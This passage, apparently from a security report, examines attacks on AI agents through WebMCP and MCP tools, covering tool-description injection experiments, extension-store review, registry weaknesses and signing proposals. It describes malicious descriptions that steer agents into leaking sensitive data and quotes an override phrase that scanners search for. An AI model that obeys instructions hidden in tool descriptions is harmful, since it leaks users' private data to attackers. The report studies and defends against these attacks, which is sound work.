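The study's results for `readOnlyHint` also conflict. When Lee and colleagues varied the parts of the definition separately, a malicious tool whose only manipulated field was this label succeeded in 87% of runs. In their wider set of attacks, a tool that relied on the label succeeded in only 6%. The tool in the first test was named `audit_logger`, while its neutral comparison had a different name. The researchers also found that a businesslike name can attract calls, so the name may explain much of the 87%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that falsely marking a tool as read-only is enough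 to mislead an agent.

In the same test, when only the input descriptions encouraged the agent to include sensitive context, Gemini called the malicious tool in every run, and GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. So the wording of an input schema can influence an agent, but apparently not every agent. The test didn't measure how readily agents fill in unnecessary fields on an otherwise honest site.

Lee and colleagues also tried two simple defences. One rejected a tool that reused an existing name but came from a different origin, and the other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. Together they reduced leakage to zero across the five attacks in the main experiment. The agents still called the target tool in most attempts, which suggests that a system can protect the data even when the agent is misled. But the researchers simulated the origins in software between the agent and the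 page. In a real browser, a script loaded directly into Fernhill's page has Fernhill's origin, so a rule that compares origins would not identify it as third-party.

The whole experiment used a polyfill, a JavaScript imitation of a browser feature, with agents running outside the browser, so the results might differ in Chrome's own version of WebMCP. The four tasks and three models are also a small sample, and the researchers chose which attacks to try. Their percentages measure how often those attacks worked once a malicious script was on the page, not how likely a Fernhill customer is to encounter such an attack.

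### Attacks outside research

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented an attack through a website's WebMCP tools outside research. Chrome for Developers wrote in June that prompt injection attacks on the web were becoming more common, but it named no incident involving WebMCP.

Criminals have already attacked users of MCP servers. In September 2025, researchers found a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, that impersonated the email service Postmark and silently sent out blind copies of users' messages. UpGuard, a security company, calls it the first malicious MCP server found on npm. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) describes a later campaign that used lookalike servers and altered copies of existing ones to steal credentials over four months. That account is an AI-generated summary of a news report,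 so its details need more caution than those of the Postmark case.

These incidents show that attackers are willing to supply malicious tools to agents, though the victims had to install or connect to something first. The lack of known WebMCP cases is weak evidence of safety, because few agents can call website tools yet. If real attacks resemble the description attacks in the Taiwanese experiment, some victims may also see their task completed and not notice anything to report.

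## Review before publication: extension stores and tool registries

People who add an extension to Chrome or Firefox rely on someone else to have checked it. An extension is a small program that runs in the browser and, like a WebMCP tool, can act on pages where the user has already signed in. Google and Mozilla have inspected extensions for more than a decade, so their stores are good evidence of what review could do for tools.

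This kind of review needs four things that WebMCP currently lacks: a gatekeeper that publishers can't easily avoid, a fixed package to inspect, a policy to judge the package by, and the power to remove it later.

### What Google and Mozilla check

To publish in the Chrome Web Store, a developer uploads the extension as a zipped bundle. One file in it, the manifest, lists the permissions the extension requests, such as access to the user's downloads or to every site she visits. According to Google's *Check on your review status*, every new extension and every new version goes through an automated review. Some also need a manual review, especially those that request sensitive permissions.

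Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists new developers, new extensions, dangerous permission requests and significant code changes as factors that can prompt a closer look. Reviewers have to check that the extension needs each permission and uses it appropriately. Google bans obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read, because it complicates these checks. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks.

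Google also re-examines published extensions periodically and when users report a problem. It typically gives developers 7 to 30 days to fix a minor violation and doesn't notify users. For a more serious violation, Google removes the extension from the store, but installed copies can keep running. If the developer hasn't fixed the problem after several weeks, Chrome disables those copies and notifies the users, who can turn them back on. Chrome permanently disables an extension on every device only for malware and other extreme violations.

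According to Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on*, the release and beta versions of Firefox install only extensions that Mozilla has signed, even if the developer offers them on a private website rather than in Mozilla's store. The signature shows that nobody has tampered with the package and lets Mozilla block a malicious extension later, as Mozilla's *Distribute your extension to the right audience* explains.

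When Mozilla announced the signing requirement in *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015), it planned to sign the extensions hosted on its own site once they had passed review. It now requires only an automated check before signing, so the signature doesn't mean that a person has read the code. Signing can take up to 24 hours, and Mozilla may review the code by hand at any time afterward.

For a manual review at Mozilla, the developer must supply the original source code and build instructions. Mozilla may reject the submission if the reviewer's build doesn't match the submitted package, according to its *Source code submission* page. Reviewers also try out the extension, using a test account if it needs a login. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* require that extensions "must function only as described", so reviewers look for false descriptions. Nobody does this when a website registers a tool.

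Both companies also ban remotely hosted code, meaning code that an extension downloads and runs after installation. Mozilla requires extensions to be self-contained. Chrome introduced its version of the rule in 2020 with Manifest V3, its current extension format, which requires developers to put all resources inside the package. Without such a rule, an extension might pass review and then fetch harmful instructions the next day.

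### How much gets past review

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015) reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted. Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. But fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection reached over 50 million users, so a review that catches nearly all malicious extensions can still miss the most harmful ones.

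*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) covers a later period, using data from ChromeStats, a service that archives the store's contents every day. Between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions for containing malware, about 4% of all extensions in the study's records. Together they had 280 million users, though this figure counts a person with two such extensions twice.

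On average, 380 days passed between a malicious extension's last update and its removal. One, TeleApp, stayed in the store for eight and a half years after its last update. Hsu and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because the malware could have been present in earlier versions. The figures could also overstate how long the malware was in the store, if an extension began fetching harmful code from a server after its last update.

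These figures cover only the malware that Google eventually found, not the malicious extensions still in the store or those Google rejected before publication, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for review. Google replied that less than 1% of extensions now contain malware, according to Techzine's *Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store*. This doesn't contradict the study, which counts removals over almost three years. In a store with 124,000 extensions, its size in February 2023, 1% would still be 1,240.

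Some of the failures look avoidable. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez found in *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three dates between January and March 2023, although none had been updated in that time. If Google had searched for copies after the first removal, it could have flagged the rest that day.

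Other failures are harder to fix, because attackers adapt to the review. Many malicious extensions asked for access to a long list of Google addresses instead of to all websites. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the extensions' developers may have wanted to avoid the closer inspection that a request for all websites brings. User ratings were little help in spotting the malware that reviewers missed. Among rated extensions, the median rating was 4.997 out of 5 for malware and 5 for extensions with no known problem.

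### An extension that changed hands

An extension can become malicious after a store has approved it. The Hacker News' *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer* (2026) describes how this happened to QuickLens, a Chrome extension with about 7,000 users that searched the screen with Google Lens. The developer offered it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. A new owner appeared on its store page on 1 February 2026, and an update on 17 February made it malicious.

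The update kept the search function working, so users had little reason to be suspicious. It also removed security headers, which websites use to restrict what scripts in their pages can do. Every five minutes, the extension requested JavaScript from an outside server, which it ran on every page the user opened by attaching it to an invisible image. A reviewer who read the package would have found the function that created images but not the malicious code, which "never appears in the extension's source files", according to John Tuckner, the researcher who analysed it.

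The ban on remote code is meant to prevent this. Manifest V3 makes such code harder to run, but a determined developer can disguise it, and the reviewer then has to recognise it. Code that removes security headers is easier to spot in the package, and Mozilla's policy forbids removing them outright.

The change of owner should also have been a warning. Google's published list of signals that prompt closer inspection includes new developers but not existing extensions that change hands. On Mozilla's site, the old owner can transfer an extension without contacting Mozilla. "Save Image as Type", a Chrome extension with more than a million users, also changed hands. According to Sims, in *Popular Chrome extension "Save Image as Type" was hijacked*, this happened in November 2025, and by the end of that month the extension contained new code that redirected shoppers to earn commissions. Google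 removed it only in early March, according to Telepolis' *Milion użytkowników Chrome na celowniku. Natychmiast to usuń*.

Some researchers think updates are reviewed less strictly than new extensions. The security company Koi made this claim about a group it calls ShadyPanda, which turned extensions malicious after they had behaved normally for about five years. Kundu's *Popular Chrome and Edge extensions go rogue* reports that one of them had carried the store's "Featured" and "Verified" badges. According to Google's documentation, all submissions go through the same review system. Both could be right, since Google also lists being new as a reason for closer review.

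Some malicious code does nothing until its owner switches it on. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had over 1.6 million downloads, after researchers found hidden code for collecting the addresses of sites users visited. According to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026), this function was off by default. A reviewer who only tried the extension would have seen no data leave the browser. SC Media also warned that people who had installed ModHeader were still at risk after its removal.

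In another case, the package contained hardly anything to review. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions, with 13.4 million users, that hijacked searches to collect referral payments. One of them, Safe Game Search, consisted of a manifest and three icons, according to Melablog's *Queste estensioni di Chrome sono pericolose*. The manifest replaced the browser's default search engine, and everything else happened on the operators' servers. Chrome warned users about the new search settings, but not about where their searches would go. Fernhill's `add_to_basket` could similarly be one line that sends a request to a server, where other code determines whether to place an order.

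### Registries for MCP servers and agent skills

Users of MCP often find servers through a registry, a public list to which developers submit their work. Many registries review submissions much less than extension stores do. The official MCP Registry verifies that a publisher controls the namespace in the server's name, such as a domain or a GitHub account, but leaves it to others to inspect the code. The namespace check makes it harder to pose as an established company, but a dishonest publisher can still publish under its own name.

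*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports the largest measurement here, covering 67,057 server listings collected from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mainly publish links to code stored elsewhere, and 99% of those links point to GitHub. Li and Gao tested whether the links worked and whether a stranger could take over the accounts behind them. They then scanned the code for known types of vulnerability and the tool descriptions for suspicious wording.

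| Registry | Deleted accounts a stranger could claim | Renamed accounts a stranger could claim | Servers with vulnerable code | Servers with suspicious descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 111 | 98 | 377 | 6 |
| MCP Market | 95 | 50 | 148 | 2 |
| MCP Store | 5 | 155 | 151 | 9 |
| Pulse MCP | 1 | 1 | 157 | 1 |
| Total | 212 | 304 | 833 | 18 |

Extension stores avoid the weakness shown in the first two columns by keeping the package themselves. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, the name becomes available again after 90 days. An attacker can then register it and upload a malicious server at the old address, and the registry will list that server as though nothing had changed. Renaming an account creates the same problem, because GitHub redirects the old address only until someone claims it. A registry that checks ownership only when the developer submits the server would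 miss both changes.

The third column counts mistakes, not attacks. For example, an attacker might be able to send a vulnerable server text that the server runs as code. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers on mcp.so by hand and found four false alarms. Some listings led to the same code, so the totals may include duplicates.

Li and Gao report no real attacks among the 18 suspicious descriptions. Most belonged to demonstrations of attacks, including one from a server named "damn vulnerable". Another five told the model to call a second tool, apparently because their authors didn't know that some agents can confuse tools with the same name.

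However, their scanner looked only for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels such as "important". The long descriptions in the Taiwanese WebMCP experiment, which used the language of compliance rules, might well have passed. A false description would also pass if it contained none of the listed words, because the scanner never ran the tools to see what they did.

Even a careful registry may not control which version of a tool a user runs. Many people start MCP servers with a command that can fetch the latest version from npm each time, so the version a reviewer inspected may no longer be the one in use. Other servers run on the developer's machines, and the user's settings contain only a web address. OpenAI and Anthropic review the apps and connectors in their own directories, but a reviewer who tests how a remote server behaves can't prevent its code from changing afterward.

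Marketplaces for agent *skills* (packages of instructions, and often code, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task) must also decide how much to block. ClawHub, one such marketplace, publishes the results of automated checks. One of its skills, *WebMCP*, helps developers add tools to a website. All 66 antivirus vendors that examined it rated it clean, but NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner designed for skills, reported seven problems. The most serious is that the skill's code accepts commands from any page that can send it a message, without checking the sender's origin, so a hostile page in a frame might be able to run the site's tools.

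The two results are compatible, because antivirus programs mostly look for known malware and the skill's problem appears to be careless design. But a user who saw only "66/66" would get the wrong impression. Among extensions, Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez found that antivirus programs detected only 1% of the malware that Google had flagged. ClawHub leaves the decision to users, advising them to install the skill only if they are prepared to repair the code before using it in production.

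### Why a web page is harder to review

If websites needed approval before agents could use their tools, Fernhill would give the reviewer a test account, as extension developers do for Mozilla. The reviewer would ask an agent to add two lamps to the basket and check that this didn't place an order. But Fernhill's server can identify the account making each request, so a dishonest shop could make the tool work correctly for the test account but charge other users.

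An extension can also behave differently for different users, but everyone on a given version has the same package, which a researcher can inspect later. A website has no such package and can send each visitor different code, often for ordinary reasons such as language or whether the visitor has signed in. Some tools also appear only partway through a visit, like the filter in Cloudflare's hotel example, so a reviewer might never reach them. Banning remotely hosted code would not work for websites, because a web page consists of remotely hosted code.

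Updates are an even bigger problem. Fernhill might change its pages several times a day, while extension reviews usually take days. If every change needed approval, Fernhill couldn't quickly correct a misleading description. But a dishonest owner could do what the buyers of QuickLens did, without even submitting an update, if only the first version needed approval.

The number of sites also matters, but perhaps less than it seems, because many shops share the same software. The Chrome Web Store gained about 2,700 extensions a month in the period that Hsu and colleagues studied, while the web has many millions of sites. But a reviewer could inspect the ten tools that Shopify supplies and cover every storefront that uses them unchanged. This would be worth doing, though it wouldn't cover tools that a shop's owner or another company's script adds to the page.

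Today Fernhill can publish a website without asking anyone. If its tools needed approval, the gatekeepers would probably be browser makers and AI companies, some of which have commercial interests in where people shop. A small shop could wait weeks for an answer or never learn why it was rejected. This would be a heavy burden to impose for a check that a dishonest shop could evade with a second version of its page.

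A strict review requirement might not keep agents away from bad sites. If a browser refused Fernhill's tools, the agent could still read the page and click its buttons, with the risks that Dominic Farolino describes. Users would be safer only if the agent also refused to interact with unapproved sites in these other ways.

Removal would transfer from extension stores to website tools more easily than review would. A browser could stop accepting tools from an origin after confirmed reports of abuse, without approving the site first. This would protect later visitors but not the first victims, and a fraudster could move to a new domain. Removing an offender's products one at a time is slow even in a store that knows the developer's account. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, one developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store.

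### Reviewing fewer sites, or the agents instead

Review could be limited to tools that move money or handle medical records, where mistakes do the most harm and users might accept a delay. Banks and hospitals are also easier to identify than anonymous publishers, and most have a reputation to lose.

It is hard to decide which tools belong in the category. Reviewers can't rely on a tool's own labels, because a dishonest shop would leave out `consequentialHint`. An agent could refuse to give card details to an unreviewed tool, but this wouldn't stop an `add_to_basket` tool that secretly places an order with a card the shop already has on file. To prevent that, reviewers would have to cover every shop that stores cards, which is no longer a small group. A company could still approve a few sites for its own agents, but it would not be claiming to have inspected the rest of the web.

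Reviewing the agents is more promising. An agent that comes as a browser extension is a package, and Google already inspects it before listing it. In June, Chrome for Developers wrote that Google might update the Chrome Web Store's policies to reflect what it learns about agents in extensions. A new policy could turn some of Chrome's current advice into requirements. For instance, reviewers could test whether an agent asks before buying something or rejects tool results above a set length. If they did this well, one review would help a user on every site she visited.

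Store review has let bad extensions through. In December 2025, the security company OX Security reported two AI assistants for Chrome to Google. Together they had about 900,000 users. According to IT Magazine's *KI-Chats von 900'000 Nutzern könnten abgeflossen sein*, the extensions asked permission to collect anonymous analytics data, but sent entire ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every 30 minutes. Google said the next day that it would investigate, but both extensions were still available when OX Security published its findings.

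An agent's package may also leave out its most important part, the language model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can replace it without submitting a new version of the extension. Mozilla forbids extensions to conceal what they do by basing decisions on outside resources. An agent that gets each step from a remote model fits awkwardly with this rule, even if it conceals nothing. Reviewers could still check the fixed parts, such as a confirmation screen that appears before every purchase whatever the model decides. Agents built into a browser or a desktop app, such as ChatGPT's desktop app, don't come through an extension store, so their makers would have to accept a similar inspection from someone else.

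### Which of the five failures review would stop

Review would help most against hidden instructions. Tool descriptions are usually short, and a person who reads the one for Fernhill's stock checker can see that it shouldn't mention the customer's home address. Scanners can help with large numbers of tools, though keyword lists are too easy to evade. But on a website, a reviewer can vouch only for the definition that the site showed her.

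Checking source code and using a test account, as Mozilla does, would expose carelessly written false descriptions and probably some carefully written ones. It can't expose a server that behaves differently when it detects the tester, or one that starts placing orders after the test.

The fixed package is the main reason extension review helps against third-party registration. Mozilla accepts only unmodified release versions of outside libraries in an extension, so a reviewer knows what the other company's code contains. A reviewer can't be sure of this with Fernhill's chat widget, because its code is loaded from its maker's server on each visit and may have changed since the review.

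Review can stop a later change only if every update goes back to the reviewer and the important behaviour stays inside the package. Websites meet neither condition. Extension stores meet the first, but QuickLens kept important behaviour outside its package.

A reviewer can do little about contaminated output, because strangers can write it after she has finished her review. At most, she could insist that Fernhill mark its search tool with `untrustedContentHint`.

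## Signatures: what they prove about a tool

An agent that relies on a reviewer's week-old approval of Fernhill's tools needs to know whether the page still offers the same definitions. It can check this with a digital signature, which the signer makes with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can verify. The check doesn't establish whether the signed definition describes the tool honestly.

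### Signing `add_to_basket`

Assay, a project that makes security software for MCP, has published a signing format that is easy to follow on the Fernhill example.

Fernhill first has to settle which bytes it is signing. Tool definitions use JSON, a text format in which the same definition can appear with its parts in a different order or with different spacing. A hash would treat each variant as a different text. Assay therefore converts the definition to a canonical form, with a fixed order and no optional spaces. Without its function, `add_to_basket` becomes one line of 248 bytes:

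```
{"description":"Put a product in the customer's basket. Does not place an order.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"productId":{"type":"string"},"quantity":{"type":"integer"}},"required":["productId","quantity"],"type":"object"},"name":"add_to_basket"}
```

Fernhill then adds a prefix that gives the type of document and the length of each part, so that nobody can pass off the signed bytes as something else. A signing program hashes the result and combines the hash with Fernhill's private key to produce the signature. Assay's format stores the signature next to the definition, along with a separate hash of the definition, a key identifier, the time of signing and the public key.

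An agent that receives the tool sets the signature aside, rebuilds the canonical line and uses Fernhill's public key to check the signature against that line. It should do this before the model reads the description, because a hidden instruction can take effect as soon as the model reads it.

Suppose an intruder changes "Does not place an order" to "Does now place an order". The agent computes a different hash and the check fails, though the failure doesn't show what changed or why. Other changes have no effect on a signature that covers only the definition:

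| What changes | Does Fernhill's signature still verify? |
|---|---|
| One word of the description | No |
| The spacing or order of the JSON | Yes, because the canonical form is the same |
| The function after `execute` | Yes |
| What Fernhill's server does with the request | Yes |
| The text the tool returns | Yes |
| The website that offers the definition | Yes, unless the signed bytes include the origin |

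In the case described in the last row, a fraudulent shop could copy Fernhill's signed definition and present it as its own tool. Fernhill can prevent this by including its origin in what it signs. It could also include a hash of the function's source code, but the browser would have to check this, since the agent never receives the function. If the function only sends a request to Fernhill's server, the hash would not cover the code that decides whether to place an order.

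Some website tools would be awkward to sign. In the declarative version of WebMCP, the browser builds the definition from a form, so Fernhill would have to predict the browser's output exactly. A shop with descriptions in English and French would need a signature for each. If a description included today's stock, Fernhill would have to sign it whenever the stock changed, probably with a private key on its web server. Anyone who broke into the server might then be able to use the key.

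### Pinning without a signature

An agent can detect changes to a tool's definition even if Fernhill signs nothing. It stores the hash of the definition that the user or a reviewer approved, and compares it with the hash of the definition the page offers later. This is called pinning. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design document for its signing feature, notes that Assay's software pinned tools before it could verify signatures.

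Pinning depends on the first version being good. If nobody has reviewed the tool, the agent can accept the first definition it sees and watch for changes, which is called trust on first use. This may work for an agent that orders from the same shop every week, but it doesn't protect a customer who visits a fraudulent shop once. If the first definition contains a hidden instruction, the agent will treat the malicious version as the correct one.

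The agent also has to decide whether to pin the tool's definition or the publisher's key. If it pins the definition, even a spelling correction raises an alarm, and an agent that visits hundreds of shops could raise many. If it pins the key, it accepts any new description that Fernhill signs, including a dishonest one, without raising an alarm. Pinning only the key therefore makes sense when the user trusts the publisher to make future changes, which requires more trust than accepting one version of a tool.

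### Whose keys count, and what happens when one is stolen

Assay's format includes the public key next to the signature. An agent that used this key without checking where it came from would learn very little. An impostor could create a new key pair, sign a false definition and attach the matching public key, and the signature would still verify.

Operating systems rely on a company to connect signing keys to developers. Apple issues certificates to registered developers, and a Mac checks the signature when someone first opens a downloaded app. For Windows, commercial certificate authorities verify a company's name before certifying its key. Nobody does the same for the publishers of website tools. A browser maker or AI company could start, but it would have to decide which websites should get a certificate and what to do about the rest.

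A certificate also identifies a developer but doesn't show that the program is safe. The fraudster at fernhill-lamps.example could get one and sign a tool that steals card numbers.

If a thief copies Fernhill's private key, nobody can tell the thief's signatures from Fernhill's. This happened with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Its developers signed some of its drivers with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, and Windows accepted the drivers as genuine.

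The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation, in which the owner or the certificate's issuer announces that the key is no longer valid. Agents have to receive the announcement and decide whether to accept older signatures from the same key. They can't rely on a signature's date to tell whether it was made before the theft, because a thief can put any date on it. In Assay's format, the time of signing appears to lie outside the signed bytes, so anyone could change it without invalidating the signature. An independent record of when each signature first appeared, such as a public log, would make backdating harder.

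### Old definitions with valid signatures

An attacker may not need the signing key. Suppose Fernhill's order-tracking tool once asked agents for the customer's full address, and Fernhill later signed a version that asks only for the order number. An intruder on Fernhill's server could put the old version back, which is called a rollback attack. The old version's signature would still be valid because Fernhill signed it.

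An agent that has a record of version 12 can refuse version 11, but an agent visiting Fernhill for the first time has no earlier version to compare against. The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates, covers this case with additional signed files. One of them identifies the current release and expires after a short time, perhaps a day. An attacker can replay an old copy of this file only until it expires. After that, the program can detect that it may be missing an update.

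The framework also uses different keys for different tasks. The key for the short-lived file has to be online because it is used every day. The keys that approve new releases can stay offline, and several people may have to sign together with the most important keys, which can replace all the others. If Fernhill used this system, an intruder who took the online key could delay an update but could not approve a new tool definition. This is a lot of administration for a small lamp shop, so the companies that supply shop software would probably have to do it.

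*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 types of threat to MCP systems. It puts rollback under "missing integrity verification", along with unsigned definitions, clients that store no hashes and servers that load new code while running. It recommends signing definitions, storing hashes, requiring approval for new versions and keeping a permanent record of changes.

One of the taxonomy's scenarios shows why a signature on a tool's definition isn't enough. An attacker breaks into the content network from which an approved server loads its code and replaces the files. The tool's name and description stay the same, so neither a signature nor a stored hash of the definition would detect the attack. The taxonomy also recommends watching for unexpected changes in a tool's behaviour, which might detect it.

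### ETDI and other proposals for MCP

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) is the most detailed proposal for signed tools. It describes an "Enhanced Tool Definition Interface" that extends MCP with signatures, version numbers and checks on what each tool may do.

The ETDI paper first addresses impersonation. In its example, an attacker copies the description and schema of a document scanner from a company called TrustedSoft and offers the copy under the same name. An ordinary MCP client can't tell the two apart and may hide the real one as a duplicate. Under ETDI, the publisher signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version and list of permissions, and the client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the check fails, the client can hide the tool, block it or show a warning.

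Bhatt and colleagues call this kind of impersonation "tool poisoning", a term that other MCP researchers use for hidden instructions, so their claim to stop tool poisoning is easy to misread. ETDI would expose a stranger who pretended to be TrustedSoft, but not TrustedSoft itself if the company signed a description with an instruction hidden in it.

The second target is a tool that changes after the user has approved it. ETDI requires a new version number for every change to a definition, and the client asks the user to approve each new version. If the contents have changed but the version number has not, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again. A more cautious client would reject the definition without asking, because a correctly signed definition that breaks the numbering rule suggests either a serious mistake by the publisher or a stolen key.

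The paper handles old versions less completely. Its sample procedure logs a warning and lets the client's policy determine whether to allow, warn about or block them. If the client allows one, the procedure saves it as the approved version without asking the user, and the client no longer has a record of having seen a newer one. The listing is a simplified sketch, and a real implementation could easily correct this, but The Update Framework has explicit rules for exactly this case.

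ETDI can also tie a tool to OAuth, the account-access scheme that MCP already uses. An identity provider, a service that vouches for who someone is, issues a signed token for a particular version of a tool. The provider is responsible for revoking the token if something goes wrong, but each client has to decide which providers to trust and accept tokens only from those.

Finally, Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine, a program that permits or denies each call based on the tool making it, the requested action, the file or service involved, and circumstances such as the time and the user's department. For example, the engine could let a tool read public documents but not the annual report. Another component tracks which tools have called which others, to stop a tool with few permissions from acting through one with more.

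In one of the paper's examples, these policy checks matter more than the signature. A "Daily Wallpaper" tool gains the user's trust, and its owner then changes the server code so that the tool also uploads financial documents. The tool's version number stays at 1.0. ETDI suggests that publishers include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts, so that a change to the contract would require a new version. But the owner could add the upload without changing the contract. The signature would remain valid, and only a restriction on reading files could stop the tool. Such a restriction would do little for Fernhill's tools, because a policy engine on the customer's computer can't detect Fernhill's server charging her card.

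Bhatt and colleagues link to a modified version of MCP's Python software to show that the design is feasible. They report no experiments, so it isn't known how many attacks ETDI would stop, how much delay it would add or how people would respond to its requests for approval. They acknowledge that ETDI would need wide adoption and that publishers would have to manage keys, tokens and policies.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), one of several simpler schemes, proposes an envelope around MCP's existing messages, so that the core protocol can stay as it is. The envelope includes signatures for messages and tool definitions, protection against replayed messages, and cryptographic agent identities bound to an origin. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the August version expires in February 2027.

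*Tool Metadata Poisoning*, by gkanellopoulos, presents another scheme, CTMS, as a way to prevent attacks through rewritten descriptions, whether the server is compromised or malicious. CTMS can prevent them on a compromised server if the intruder lacks the signing key, but the owner of a malicious server can sign the malicious description.

Assay has gone furthest towards something people can use. It has released signing and verification with a key stored on the developer's computer, but as of February 2026 it had not finished a version based on short-lived keys and a public log.

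#### Whether MCP has adopted signing

MCP's core specification had not adopted signatures for tool definitions by December 2026. Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote in *MCPGuard* (October 2025) that MCP implementations did not require anyone to sign versions, audit changes or verify where updates came from. Shen and colleagues found the same gap in March 2026.

The specification's current version is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists changes that include stricter checks on authorisation servers and a requirement to state how long a client may cache a list of tools, but no signatures or hashes for the tools. Two of the changes could help anyone who wants to add pinning. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, and the list no longer varies from one connection to another. The stated reason for the consistent order is caching, but it also lets a client hash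 the whole list without false alarms from reordering.

The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to a November blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026). A separate post that month introduced a draft extension for file transfers that lets a tool require a hash of each file it receives. The agent would then have to supply an integrity check for the files it sends, although the tool's own definition has none.

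### A signed tool that leaks data

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., November 2026) tested what happens when the publisher of a signed tool is the attacker. A precedent is XZ, a compression program whose official releases in 2024 contained a hidden backdoor. The tested tools ran as MCP servers on the user's computer, and their signatures covered the complete package, including the code, which is much stronger than signing only a tool's definition.

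One example is a tool that extracts text from scanned documents using an outside service. The user first gives it a salary sheet that the service is not allowed to see, and later an invoice that the service is allowed to see. The tool processes both correctly, but it secretly keeps the salary sheet in memory and attaches it to the request it sends for the invoice. The tool's signature is valid, and the request goes to a service the tool is allowed to use.

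Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code, based on 15 kinds of attack. They planted a random marker in every confidential item and checked whether any marker reached a recipient without permission to see it. Every release passed signature verification and did its advertised job. The main test had 51 attack cases, each run three times under six sets of defences:

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 | Share |
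|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| Adding confidentiality labels to the tool's output | 108 | 70.6% |
| Also limiting the files and destinations it can reach | 51 | 33.3% |
| Also restarting the tool for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| One clean copy per call, with all of the call's data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Separate copies for recipients with different permissions | 0 | 0% |

In six of the 114 runs, the agent forwarded the data, so the researchers attribute 108 leaks to the tools. The signature check accepted every malicious release, so the 39 runs without a leak are not evidence that signatures prevent leaks. The hidden code in those runs failed to send data out for some other reason.

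The last row is the researchers' own defence, which they call germline execution. The computer keeps a process that has loaded the tool but never received user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of this process and gives each copy only the data that the recipients of its output may see. If a call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet, the copy that contacts the outside service gets only the invoice. A second copy gets both documents and returns the result to the agent, but the computer blocks its requests to the service. The computer then deletes both copies. The hidden code still runs, but it can't steal the salary sheet because the copy that can reach the service never received it.

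If the second copy's blocked requests differ from the first copy's, the tool may have tried to include confidential data in them, and the system can run it again to find out. If it did, the signature ties the misbehaviour to an exact release that the publisher approved.

Germline execution was fairly fast. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. In a test where a language model chose the tool calls, the agent completed all seven tasks with every malicious release, so a user who judged the tool by its results would have noticed nothing, as in the Taiwanese WebMCP experiment. When a signature and a pinned key were the only checks, the tool that stored documents leaked two markers each time, and another release leaked 28.

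Aun and colleagues also tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls which files and destinations a tool can use. It is unrelated to the paper by Wang and colleagues. Its stronger configurations blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address. The document-storing tool still leaked data in every trial under all seven configurations, because it sent the data to a permitted address.

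The zero in the table applies to attacks the researchers wrote by hand and to leaks their markers could reveal. A separate test of 91 attacks written by a language model also found no leaks under germline execution. Both results depend on someone labelling the user's data correctly. The method protects only confidentiality, so it doesn't stop a tool that deletes a file or places an unwanted order without leaking data.

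Germline execution would be hard to apply to Fernhill because the agent's operator can copy a program on its own computer, but not Fernhill's server. For remote tools, Aun and colleagues label each reply as possibly containing anything the tool was ever allowed to see. In a small test, this stopped two leaks but also blocked three public posts by an honest tool, compared with one under ordinary labels. A website's customer is better protected if the agent never sends Fernhill the confidential data.

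### What a signature adds to a secure connection

Fernhill's page already arrives over HTTPS, which proves that it came from fernhill.example. A signature made with a key on the same web server would add little, since an intruder who controlled the server could sign anything. Signing helps when Fernhill keeps the key somewhere else, for example on a hardware device that an employee connects only when Fernhill releases a new tool.

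An intruder on the web server could then change the page but not sign a new description. The same applies to a company that delivers Fernhill's pages through its content network. HTTPS can't stop that company from changing the page, because the browser's secure connection ends at the company's machines.

For this to work, the agent must get Fernhill's public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, or remember it from an earlier visit. It must also know that Fernhill signs its tools. Otherwise the intruder can replace the signed tools with unsigned ones, and the agent will assume that Fernhill is one of the many sites that don't sign. ETDI lets clients block unsigned tools, which is practical for a company with 20 approved MCP servers, but an agent that did so on today's web would have no website tools to use.

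WebMCP has no field for a signature, so Fernhill would have to publish its signatures elsewhere, perhaps in a separate file on its site. Agents would have to know where to look, and no browser would check the signatures. Adding an agreed location and format to the draft would be a modest change compared with store review, and sites that didn't want to sign could ignore it.

Even then, the intruder could leave the signed description alone and replace the function behind it. A signature on the definition protects against him only if he needs to change what the model reads, for instance to make it send personal data that the real tool never requests.

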